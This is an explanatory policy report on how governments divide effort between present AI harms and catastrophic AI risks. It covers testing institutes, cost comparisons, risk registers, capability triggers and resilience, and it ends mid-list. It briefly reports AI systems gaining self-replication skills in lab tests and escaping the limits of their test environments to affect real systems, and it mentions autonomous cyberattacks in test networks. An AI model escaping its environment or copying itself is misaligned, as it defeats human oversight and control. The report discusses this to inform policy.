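# How governments balance present AI harms against catastrophic AI risks

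## What governments are balancing

Governments that write strategies for artificial intelligence (AI) have to deal with two kinds of harm. AI systems in everyday use already produce sexual images of people without their consent, make wrong decisions about who gets a job or a benefit, and help criminals defraud people. The most capable systems could also contribute to much larger harms, such as a deliberately started epidemic or a loss of human control over the systems themselves. No government has enough money, specialists or parliamentary time to act on all of this at once, so every AI strategy divides effort between the two kinds of harm, even where no minister has set out the division.

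Suppose a technology department has room for one AI bill in the coming year. Its officials could draft a law against AI-enabled fraud and deepfakes (synthetic images, audio or video that pass for recordings of real people), and victims might notice the difference soon after it took effect. Or they could draft a law that lets a minister order developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, to test a model or hold it back. The second law might prevent a disaster, but nobody could be sure afterwards that it had.

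British ministers have faced much the same choice as this imaginary department. In December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians called for stricter AI rules. Their main worry was superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities). At about the same time, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said she was especially worried about teenagers' use of chatbots. A review of gaps in the Online Safety Act followed. Ten months later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that legislators were still torn between concerns about future catastrophe and present harm.

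### Present harm and catastrophic risk

Present harm means damage that AI systems already cause. Standard examples are fraud, discrimination, deepfake abuse and wrong automated decisions, which many writers call near-term risks. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026), a study of African AI policy, cites Kenya's 2022 elections, when altered audio clips and social media bots helped to amplify ethnic tensions. Present harms can also be close to catastrophic risks. Breese's list of present harms includes a false intelligence report that had already been produced and could have escalated into warfare.

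Catastrophic risk is the possibility of very large or irreversible damage from AI, which could come from people misusing a model or from the model's own behaviour. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, distinguished between these two sources in a 2025 letter about the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models.

On misuse, AISI found that non-experts with access to AI models were almost five times more likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol for recreating a virus than those with only internet access (Transformer, *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*). This shows a barrier falling, but it doesn't measure the chance of an attack, because a protocol is only one of many steps toward a weapon. On control, AISI tested some of the skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet, and success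 rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI added that models would probably fail to do this outside the laboratory, and that it had no evidence yet of a model trying it unprompted.

By November 2026, AISI was warning Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It said it was highly uncertain about this, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

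### Four questions inside "near-term" and "long-term"

Present AI harms are usually labelled "near-term" and catastrophic risks "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that writers use these labels for several distinctions besides timing, sometimes mixing them within a single definition. One author, for example, defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the technology is. Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four dimensions, each a matter of degree: whether the concern is about current AI capabilities or much more advanced ones, whether the impacts are immediate or far off, how certain the impacts are, and how extreme they are.

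They wrote for researchers who choose projects. For a government that chooses between measures, a slightly different set of questions is more useful:

1. When does the harm arrive? (This joins their first two dimensions, which both concern time.)
2. How certain is it?
3. How large is it?
4. Can anyone reverse it?

They list the duration of consequences among the things the labels conflate, although reversibility is not one of their four dimensions. Reversibility matters a great deal to a legislature, which has more room to wait and learn when a court or a later parliament can undo a mistake.

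The table places four risks on these questions. The placings are judgements, and a reader may well dispute some of them.

| Risk | When? | How certain? | How large? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled fraud | Now | Well established | Small to severe for each victim, large in total | Partly: victims recover some of the money |
| Biased automated decisions | Now | Established, though hard to spot in a single case | One person at a time, often within the same groups | Single decisions yes, lasting inequality perhaps not |
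| AI-assisted cyberattack on essential services | Now | Attacks occur; the worst case is uncertain | From days of lost service to national disruption | Mostly, apart from any deaths |
| Loss of human control over AI | Unknown, possibly within years | Very uncertain | Potentially everyone | Perhaps not at all |

Cyberattacks are hard to classify as either a present harm or a catastrophic risk. In November 2026 an attack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham said that AI had assisted it. That attribution is provisional, because his office based it on the speed and nature of the attack while investigators were still working. The National Cyber Security Centre has advised Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years. Ministers who fund cyber defence are therefore responding both to damage that has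 already begun and to much worse damage that may never happen.

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" can mislead. Biased decisions are usually classed as a near-term harm, but they may also have long-term consequences. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether the injustices of today's algorithms could have lasting and irreversible effects on inequality. Loss of control may be more urgent than the label "long-term" implies. AISI told Burnham that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement, had come a lot closer in recent months. AISI may be wrong, but the label is not evidence against its assessment.

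Confusion over dates has also led people to argue past each other. Prunkl and Whittlestone recall that the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with survey data showing that few experts expected such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never depended on such systems arriving soon. The two sides actually disagreed about whether work on the problem today was important and could achieve anything, which better forecasts would not have settled.

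The argument between the two camps is older than the present policy debate. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) named them "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed to reconcile them through their common interest in AI. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) went further and called the split a mistake. They argued that people who worry about the distant future should attend to the present, because research directions, policies and collaborations that begin now could shape what happens later. They also argued that people who work on present problems could use the other camp's forecasting and contingency planning.

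These connections give researchers good reason to cooperate, but a finance minister who accepts all of them still has one budget to divide. Clearer questions also don't remove disagreements about values. Prunkl and Whittlestone point out that someone who thinks help should go first to the worst-off people alive today will tend to choose work on fairness and social justice, whatever the answers on certainty and scale. They also see a real tension between working on problems that are certain and working on problems that could be extreme.

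### What a government has to allocate

Even spending, the easiest resource to count, is hard to divide between present harms and catastrophic risks. The British Budget of 2026 provided £500 million on top of an earlier £200 million, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The new money covers testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Some of it addresses catastrophic risk and some addresses attacks that already happen, but the announcement doesn't give the amount for each.

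Expert staff are scarcer than the budget figures suggest. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July 2026 that people who can test advanced models could easily earn more in the private sector. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he hopes to bring them into government for limited "tours of duty".

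A parliament can pass only so many bills in a session, and one contested clause can hold up the bills behind it. Britain's last big digital bill, the Data (Use and Access) Bill, went back and forth between the two Houses largely over AI and copyright. By September 2026 the country still had no general AI law. Labour backbencher Alex Sobel had introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, but according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, it would not get much further without government backing.

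Governments use legislative time to create legal powers. A statutory duty, which is a legal obligation enforced by a penalty, still binds a company when its interests change, whereas a voluntary commitment may not. In October 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, replied that the government's plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

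Diplomatic effort is limited too, since a country that chairs an international group can put only one subject at the top of the agenda. Burnham has chosen AI for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, and wants a "Manchester Compact" built on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. He has also set up a Cabinet committee on AI and will chair it himself, which will take up some of his limited time as prime minister.

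### AISI, CAISI and voluntary access

Two small institutions do much of the technical work on frontier risk. The UK's AISI, set up in 2023 and called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, studies what the most advanced models can do in areas such as cyber security, biology and chemistry, and looks for ways around their safeguards. It also covers some present harms. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) listed fraud and child sexual abuse in its remit alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks, but not bias. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. It was originally the US AI Safety Institute and was recently renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives about $10 million a year, one-eighth of AISI's budget,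 according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

Neither body is a regulator, and both depend on what developers agree to show them. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and described how the testing works. A developer gives the centre a model before public release, often with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the model can do, not only what it refuses to do. The testers study capabilities and risks relevant to national security, sometimes in classified settings. Their findings inform the government and may lead the developer to improve the product. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements, so all five of the largest US developers were now taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI had completed more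 than 40 evaluations by then. Yet neither the federal government nor the companies are legally required to heed the results, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Companies can also stop giving governments access to their models. Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model on 1 September 2026 without giving AISI early access, the first time it had done this with one of its models, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. By October, AISI was again testing major US models before release, but it had no legal power to require this. CAISI is vulnerable for a different reason, because it depends on the White House. Transformer reported that the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments in June, and in November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that it still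 had no permanent leader.

### Growth and national security

The imaginary department with its one bill would not decide alone. A finance ministry would ask whether either law might drive away investment, and the intelligence agencies would ask which one helped against hostile states. Economic growth and national security therefore compete for the same money, people and time, and a government can prioritize either at the expense of addressing both kinds of AI risk.

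In Britain, Burnham's AI Taskforce exists to transform public services and "unlock growth and prosperity", according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. It answers partly to Narayan, the minister who also answers Parliament's questions about loss of control. When an MP asked whether the government's modelling of frontier risks was adequate, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that AISI works with the national security community to ensure that AI delivers on its potential for UK growth. His reply touched on three of the four claims governments are balancing. In Washington, the tension is partly about where CAISI sits. Its parent department's main mission is economic growth, and Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered moving the centre elsewhere for that reason.

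Where budgets are tighter, economic growth can take priority over other goals. Iluobe and Selvan read the AI strategies of 13 African countries and the African Union, and rated the emphasis on development as high in all 14. They rated attention to safety as low in six, and where safety did appear, it mostly concerned present problems such as disinformation, privacy and bias. These ratings are their own judgments of published strategies, which may differ from what governments do. Iluobe and Selvan find it incomplete to explain the pattern by saying that safety is a luxury for countries short of electricity and clinics, because several of the harms in question have already reached Africa.

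The effect of national security concerns is less predictable. They can lead governments to fund the tests that catastrophic risk calls for, since a model that helps make a pathogen or break into a power grid is a security problem for any government. They can also obstruct those tests. President Donald Trump has made winning the AI race against China a top priority, and in September 2026 his administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* attributes the account to Politico, with confirmation from a British official. The stated aim was to ensure that American models were secure before partners received them, but the request immediately threatened access for AISI, the better-funded of the two testing institutes.

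## How frequent harms and rare catastrophes can be compared

Suppose a finance ministry receives two bids for the same £50 million, one to fight AI-enabled fraud and one to test frontier models for dangerous abilities. It needs a common scale to compare them. Several exist, but they can lead to opposite choices because each requires officials to know different things about the future.

### Expected loss and what a pound buys

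Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by the damage it would do. Fraud that is certain to cost £500 million every year has an expected loss of £500 million a year. A £1 trillion catastrophe with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year has an expected loss of £1 billion a year, twice that of the fraud.

Spending should depend on how much loss each pound prevents, so a catastrophic risk doesn't necessarily deserve the money just because it is large. Nobody may know how to reduce it. People discussing AI risk often overlook this and base the size of the budget on the size of the danger. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that a minister who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether any policy would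 change that chance. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions instead, such as how the outlook would change under a different investment or diplomatic agreement.

In an invented example, Programme A costs £50 million a year and cuts by 20% a £500 million fraud loss that is certain to occur. This saves £100 million, or £2 for every £1 spent. Programme B costs the same and cuts the expected loss from a £1 trillion catastrophe by 5%, so its expected yearly saving is 5% × the yearly probability of the catastrophe × £1 trillion.

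| Yearly probability of catastrophe | Expected loss avoided by B | Return per £1 | Compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | £5 million | 10p | Far worse |
| 0.1% | £50 million | £1 | B breaks even, A returns twice as much |
| 0.2% | £100 million | £2 | Equal |
| 1% | £500 million | £10 | B returns five times as much |

If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, catastrophe is still the larger risk, but the ministry prevents more harm for the same money by fighting fraud. At 1%, it should fund Programme B without much hesitation. Over a decade, these yearly chances add up to roughly 1% and 10%. Informed people hold views at both ends of that range and well beyond it, and the ministry cannot run an experiment to find out who is right. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the UK's upper house, describes both the likelihood and the impact of losing control of autonomous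 AI as uncertain.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explained why this probability is so hard to estimate in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. A sound estimate can come from a record of similar past events, as when an insurer prices car accidents, or from a precise model of the process, as in poker. Neither exists for AI catastrophe, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that those judgements often differ by orders of magnitude. A factor of two is enough to change the ranking in the example.

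The estimates of risk reduction and damage are weak inputs too. If Programme B cuts the risk by 0.5% instead of 5%, it only breaks even at a yearly probability of 1%, and there is no record of averted AI catastrophes from which to estimate the reduction. The £1 trillion damage figure depends on which losses are counted. Someone who includes the lost lives of all future generations might put the damage at £100 trillion, and Programme B would then match Programme A at a yearly probability of one in 50,000. If extinction is treated as an infinite loss, any probability above zero outweighs every present harm, which is absurd.

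Frequent harms are easier to measure, though less so than the example suggests. One common source is the incident monitor run by the OECD, an international economic organisation. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a mainly Chinese group of companies and researchers, says the monitor recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. Software collects these records from news reports, so the rise partly reflects what journalists chose to cover, and the counts don't measure losses in pounds. A ministry might easily misjudge its fraud losses by half, but that error would still be small compared with the spread of opinion about catastrophe.

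### Likelihood-and-impact grids

Emergency planners usually place risks on a grid of likelihood against impact, rather than expressing them as a single sum of money, and look first at those that are high on both. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of a confidential assessment of this kind.

The department responsible for a risk first describes the "reasonable worst case" scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk after its experts have excluded highly unlikely ones. It then estimates the chance of this scenario occurring at least once in a fixed period. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. The estimate falls into one of five bands: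 below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25%, and above 25%.

The likelihood of a malicious act often can't be estimated from past frequency. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes the 2023 edition, explains that officials instead assess the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, then combine the three into one percentage. They score impact on seven dimensions, including deaths and injuries, essential services, economic damage and international relations. Panels of outside experts challenge the scores, and each score carries a confidence rating. The likelihood and impact scales are both logarithmic, so that a local accident and a national disaster can fit on one page.

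Two entries show how this helps a planner decide which risk calls for the larger stockpile. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen has a 5–25% likelihood and a catastrophic impact, in a scenario where up to half the population falls ill. A cyberattack on water infrastructure is in the same likelihood band, but its impact is "moderate". Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that "moderate" means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

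The grid is much less useful for choosing between Programmes A and B. Programme B barely pays for itself if the yearly probability of catastrophe is 0.1%, and equals Programme A if it is 0.2%. Over five years, those probabilities become about 0.5% and just under 1%, so the grid puts both in its 0.2–1% band. The grid also has no column for what a programme would achieve, even though a risk can stay in the worst corner for years because no affordable programme would reduce it enough to move it.

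The more serious objection is that officials remove the most extreme scenarios before they start scoring. This makes sense for a fire service or a hospital, because preparing for those scenarios would use up money needed for more likely emergencies. But the argument about AI catastrophe is largely about extreme scenarios, and a grid that leaves them out can't show whether they deserved attention.

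AI also fits badly into the register's categories. The register covers acute risks, events that call for an emergency response. Officials treat AI's evolving impact as a chronic risk, like climate change or antimicrobial resistance, and assess it by a separate method. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 of these long-term risks. When an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied in February 2026 that the technology department's separate AI risk register covered them. The guide published that summer still describes AI as chronic, although departments must now show how it makes acute events worse, for instance by automating cyberattacks. A sudden loss of control would be an acute event, but AI is classed as a chronic risk, and the published grid gives no way to compare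 such an event with a flood.

Researchers at MIT FutureTech, a group that catalogues AI risks, asked experts to spread 100 points across five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 24 AI risks over the years 2025 to 2030. This design keeps the extreme cases. An expert can show that a risk will probably do minor damage but has a small chance of doing catastrophic damage, which is impossible with a single dot on a grid. However, the published chart shows the average across all experts, and a government would want to know whether an average of 5% means that everyone said 5% or that a few people said 50%.

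### Discounting future damage

Both methods so far treat a loss as equally bad whenever it comes, but economists usually discount future losses. They divide the loss by (1 + r)^t, where r is a yearly rate and t is the number of years until the loss occurs. At an illustrative rate of 3.5%, a £1 trillion loss counts as £842 billion if it comes in five years, £179 billion in 50 years and £32 billion in a century. If Programme B prevented a catastrophe that could only happen 50 years from now, its break-even probability would rise from 0.1% to nearly 0.6%.

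Governments have sound reasons to discount ordinary future costs. Money they don't spend today can earn a return, and people in the future will probably be richer, so a given loss will hurt them less. Neither reason applies well to a catastrophe, which could make later generations poorer or prevent them from existing. Many philosophers also object to the idea that a death in 50 years matters less than a fifth as much as a death today simply because it happens later. But with a discount rate of zero, small risks to a very long future can add up to more than any present harm, and a government that acted on that calculation would hardly ever spend money on people now alive.

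For AI, the choice of discount rate may matter less than the expected date of a catastrophe, which is disputed. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which sounds similar. These are forecasts of ability, not disaster, but suppose a £1 trillion loss arrived in one of those years. Discounted from 2026 at 3.5%, it would count as £486 billion in 2047 or £45 billion in 2116, a tenfold difference that comes only from how the question was worded. Some leaders of AI companies expect human-level systems within four years, and anyone who agrees with them can largely ignore discounting.

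### Keeping options open

Irreversible damage removes choices that a government might want later. Economists call the value of keeping those choices open *option value*, and it can justify a delay that an ordinary expected-loss calculation would not justify.

In a second invented example, a government can permit a new kind of AI system now or spend a year testing it first. The system has a 90% chance of being harmless and bringing £30 billion in benefits, and a 10% chance of doing £100 billion of permanent damage. Permitting it now is worth 0.9 × £30 billion minus 0.1 × £100 billion, or £17 billion. A year of testing would lose £3 billion of the benefits, but the government could refuse permission if the tests found the danger. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × £27 billion, or £24.3 billion, which is £7.3 billion more than permitting the system now.

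Now suppose the damage is reversible, and the government could withdraw the system after losing only £5 billion. Permitting it at once would then be worth £26.5 billion, so delaying it would no longer be worthwhile. The right decision changes because the harm can be undone, even though its probability is the same.

The main objection to delay is that it helps only if the government learns something from it. If the year of tests reveals nothing and the government then permits the system, the value is £14.3 billion, less than if it had permitted the system at once. Delay can also cause irreversible losses, for example if patients die while a medical system that could have helped them is under review.

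Whether waiting will teach anything depends on the kind of uncertainty involved, and Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish two kinds. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The outcome was already fixed, and further measurements settled the question. By contrast, a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade mostly reflects events that haven't happened yet, so more observation now won't remove much of the uncertainty. They put catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers didn't intend with disastrous results, in the same class as the asteroid. They call it speculative because the true risk may turn out to be zero, and they mean this partly as a reason against drastic restrictions. But if research can show whether the danger is real, it is worth funding, and a short delay while it is done may be justified too.

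### Planning for the worst case

When officials can't estimate probabilities, they could use *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks maximin is generally a poor guide for regulators, but that it can be defensible when the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability. Many people see advanced AI in roughly this way.

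Maximin favours catastrophe prevention less reliably than its reputation suggests. Suppose that Programme B makes the £1 trillion catastrophe 5% less likely. The catastrophe could still happen, so the worst outcome under Programme B is a loss of £1 trillion plus £500 million of fraud. The worst outcome under Programme A is the same catastrophe plus only £400 million of fraud, so a strict follower of the rule would choose A. If Programme B instead made the catastrophe 5% less damaging, its worst outcome would be far better and the rule would favour B. Both versions of Programme B have the same expected loss. Maximin counts a measure's effect on the catastrophe only if it removes or shrinks the worst outcome, and much of what governments can afford to do about AI only makes that outcome less likely.

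The usual objection to maximin is that an official who ignores probability can justify any sacrifice to avoid a bad enough outcome. Sarma and colleagues see the same flaw in a milder argument, common in AI policy, that governments should prepare for the early arrival of very capable AI because preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much. They write that, taken to extremes, this argument could justify almost any level of precautionary spending. They also list drawbacks that are easy to overlook because they are spread thinly: compliance costs that favour large companies over small ones, defensive tools that rules make unusable, and research that nobody begins. A restriction also has a worst outcome of its own, because a country that forbids a kind of system might one day lack the defence it needs against someone else's.

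### Urgency against consequence

The World Internet Conference report, published in November 2026 and co-led by Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, places risks on a grid of urgency and consequence and leaves out probability. Urgency depends on how much harm is already occurring, how quickly it spreads and how long there is to intervene. Consequence depends on how many people the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. The report assigns a different kind of response to each corner of the grid.

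| Urgency | Consequence | Main response | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Local | Rapid containment | Incident reports, coordination between platforms, warnings and remedies for victims |
| Low, building up slowly | Widespread | Long-term monitoring and early adjustment | Tracking effects on jobs and schools, retraining, changes to teaching |
| High | Widespread and hard to reverse | Safeguards before release | Tests for dangerous capabilities, restrictions or delay, means to take over or shut down |
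| Low | Local and easy to correct | Routine management | Quality checks, human review, periodic reassessment |

Voice-cloning fraud probably belongs in the first row, and AI help with designing a pathogen in the third. Youth employment shows why the second row is needed. The report cites a Bank of Korea study which found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, with 268,000 of those jobs in industries highly exposed to AI. The study couldn't separate AI's effect from other changes in hiring. Figures like these give a government good reason to keep monitoring employment and to prepare training places, but not yet enough evidence for emergency measures.

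The advantage of this grid over the risk register is that officials choose a type of action as they place each risk. They can start taking down fraudulent accounts and testing models without first deciding whether fraud is "bigger" than a pandemic. The positions are temporary. A risk seen only in laboratory tests may become urgent once the capability spreads, and another may return to routine management as safeguards improve.

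But the grid has no numerical thresholds, and its writers describe the placings as qualitative comparisons. Two governments could look at the same evidence and put loss of control in different rows, one because the time to intervene may be short and the other because little harm has occurred so far. The grid also doesn't help the ministry choose between the two bids for the £50 million, since it recommends containment for fraud and testing for frontier models without ranking them. For systems that could lead to superintelligence, the report goes further and takes a position closer to maximin than to a balance of costs and benefits. It advises a cautious approach to research, development and use until developers have established that the systems are safe and controllable.

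### Capability triggers

A government can also decide in advance what evidence would make it act, instead of trying to agree on a probability. A capability trigger puts a measure into effect when AI systems are shown to have a specified ability, whenever that happens. Officials who expect the ability in 2027 and those who expect it in 2050 can support the same rule, because it imposes little burden until the ability appears.

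Sarma and colleagues apply this idea to security and safety policy. They reason that a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if no one can buy it yet. Support for research and skills, by contrast, should continue regardless of forecasts, because these investments take years to produce results. Help for workers can wait until effects on jobs and wages are measurable, provided that governments have already built the retraining schemes and benefit systems. Language models wrote most of the report's first draft under human direction and review, but its arguments about triggers are simple enough for readers to judge for themselves.

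Two kinds of evidence have been proposed as triggers that should make governments revise any assumption that advanced AI is far off. One is a system that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and the other is the automation of more than half of AI research. Both are concrete, but neither is easy to observe. The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete by how long a human expert would need, and it cautions that its estimates above 16 hours are highly uncertain. Two working weeks are about 80 hours, so a government might have no reliable way to tell when a system had reached the first trigger. AI companies have the best data on the second, but competition gives them reasons not to share it.

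The wording of a law's trigger can matter as much as the measurement. The World Internet Conference report records that frontier models have carried out multistep cyberattacks on their own in test networks without active defences. On evidence from July 2026, they could not complete an attack against a well-defended target. A law that took effect once a model could conduct "a multistep cyberattack" would already be in force, while one that specified a well-defended target would not have been, at least that summer, and officials would have had to repeat the test for every new model.

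Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional examinations and outgrown tests that their designers expected to last for years, yet no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. People disagreed about what each one meant, and the right response depended on circumstances that nobody had foreseen. Sarma and colleagues would rather use such indicators to prompt a reassessment. The World Internet Conference report instead favors setting capability thresholds in advance for cases where damage could be widespread and hard to reverse.

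A misleading test result may set off an automatic trigger and hold back a harmless product, but a trigger that only starts a review leaves the decision to ministers when companies, investors and rival governments are pressing them hardest. A workable compromise would make a modest first step automatic, such as mandatory testing or a short delay, and leave harsher measures to ministers, who would have to explain their decisions.

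Either version requires access to models before release. As the cases of AISI and CAISI show, that access currently depends on the goodwill of developers and of the White House, so a trigger could fail because nobody was allowed to examine the model. Triggers also don't entirely remove the argument about probability. Sarma and colleagues advise security planners to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would be much worse than preparing too early. This is a limited form of the argument whose extreme version they criticise, but it is easier to accept because a testing laboratory costs far less than a ban and remains useful if the forecasts are wrong.

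### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor instead want governments to build resilience, which they define as a system's capacity to deal with harm, before anyone knows which harms will come. This involves reducing both the damage when something goes wrong and the chance that a shock, such as the theft of a powerful model, leads to any damage at all.

They sort the measures into four groups. The first protects the foundations of society, including a free press and fair labour markets. The second builds the capacity to respond, through research on risks, transparency rules for developers and technical expertise in government. The third adds direct defences that should help however AI develops, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The fourth promotes competition and wide access to AI, including open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.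 They recommend this last group more cautiously, because it could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

They argue partly from the weakness of the probabilities described above and partly from the principle that a democratic state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring AI developers to hold a licence would violate that principle if the justification depended on a contested forecast, but improving security at hospitals would not. They therefore ask governments to prefer measures that would still be useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them proved wrong.

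The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers a way to check this. It describes possible futures for policymakers to plan against, without endorsing any as government policy. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reports that the five scenarios range from slow progress with less disruption than expected to rapid progress with strong growth, widespread job losses and severe risks. A department could test both £50 million programmes against all five and see which would be worthless in some of them. The test would show which programme was more robust, but not how likely each future was.

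Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, explains in more detail how resilience would work. An attacker who uses AI to design a pathogen still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and apply practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Governments can make each of those steps harder by screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps. These defences also work against attackers who don't use AI. In cyber security, Kapoor and Narayanan would extend AI-assisted testing to schools, hospitals, power grids and small public bodies, which are often poorly defended.

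They also explain why governments have done so little of this. Resilience takes legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and they think the US federal government is bad at all three. Restricting a few AI companies takes only a decision by the executive, and the burden falls on the businesses that create the risk. This explanation is plausible, but it also weakens their own proposal. A government that relies on resilience but can't coordinate its agencies well enough to build it may end up with neither defences nor restrictions.

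*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes six of Kapoor and Narayanan's claims, starting with the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. If it spreads quickly, there will be less time to strengthen the institutions around it. This criticism weakens their confidence about loss of control more than their argument about misuse, since they already accept that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They expect unreliable systems to fail in minor tasks long before anyone trusts them with important ones, but the World Internet Conference report notes that some models have already escaped the limits of their test environments and affected real systems. Resilience also assumes that enough of society survives the harm to recover from it, which may not be true in the worst scenarios.

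### Where triggers and resilience conflict

The two approaches overlap on much of what a government might do next year. A trigger is useless without a system for reporting incidents and people who can test models, and Narayanan and Kapoor include both among their measures. In their 2026 essay, they are even fairly favorable toward testing before release, which they regard as a mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare.

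Advocates of capability triggers and advocates of resilience disagree about what should happen after a worrying test. Suppose an evaluation finds that a model can discover serious software flaws much faster than any human team. Under a capability trigger, the government might delay the release or limit access to a few approved users. Advocates of resilience would object that hospitals and small software companies are among those who most need the model, so that they can find their own flaws before attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor add that keeping powerful models in few hands creates single points of failure, because many services come to depend on the same system and one leak can defeat the whole policy. They also estimate that openly available models are only months behind the most advanced ones, so a restriction would delay wide access by months at most.

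Delaying a release by a few months may be worthwhile if public bodies use the time to repair their systems. A trigger that imposed such a delay would serve both aims, but a delay without a repair programme would only postpone the problem.

Open-weight models leave less room for compromise. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to promote openness for now and to be ready to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect. But a government can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. If a later test showed that the model was dangerous, new restrictions could affect only its successors. Promoting openness therefore conflicts with their advice to stay flexible, and the conflict gets worse as models become more capable. A government that restricts release can still allow it later, but the restriction does more harm the longer it lasts, as defenders go without tools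 and a few companies gain power that a later government may find hard to take back.

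## Whether attention to catastrophe crowds out present harms

The distraction argument is the claim that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention and resources away from the damage that AI already causes. Many people who work on present harms believe this happens when ministers, journalists and funders decide which problems matter, before a ministry has bids to compare.

The dispute became prominent in 2023, when leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Extinction is the clearest case of existential risk, which also includes a collapse from which humanity could never recover. An editorial in *Nature* objected that AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, quotes its conclusion that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

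### Testing the argument premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the distraction argument from articles, blog posts and interviews. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
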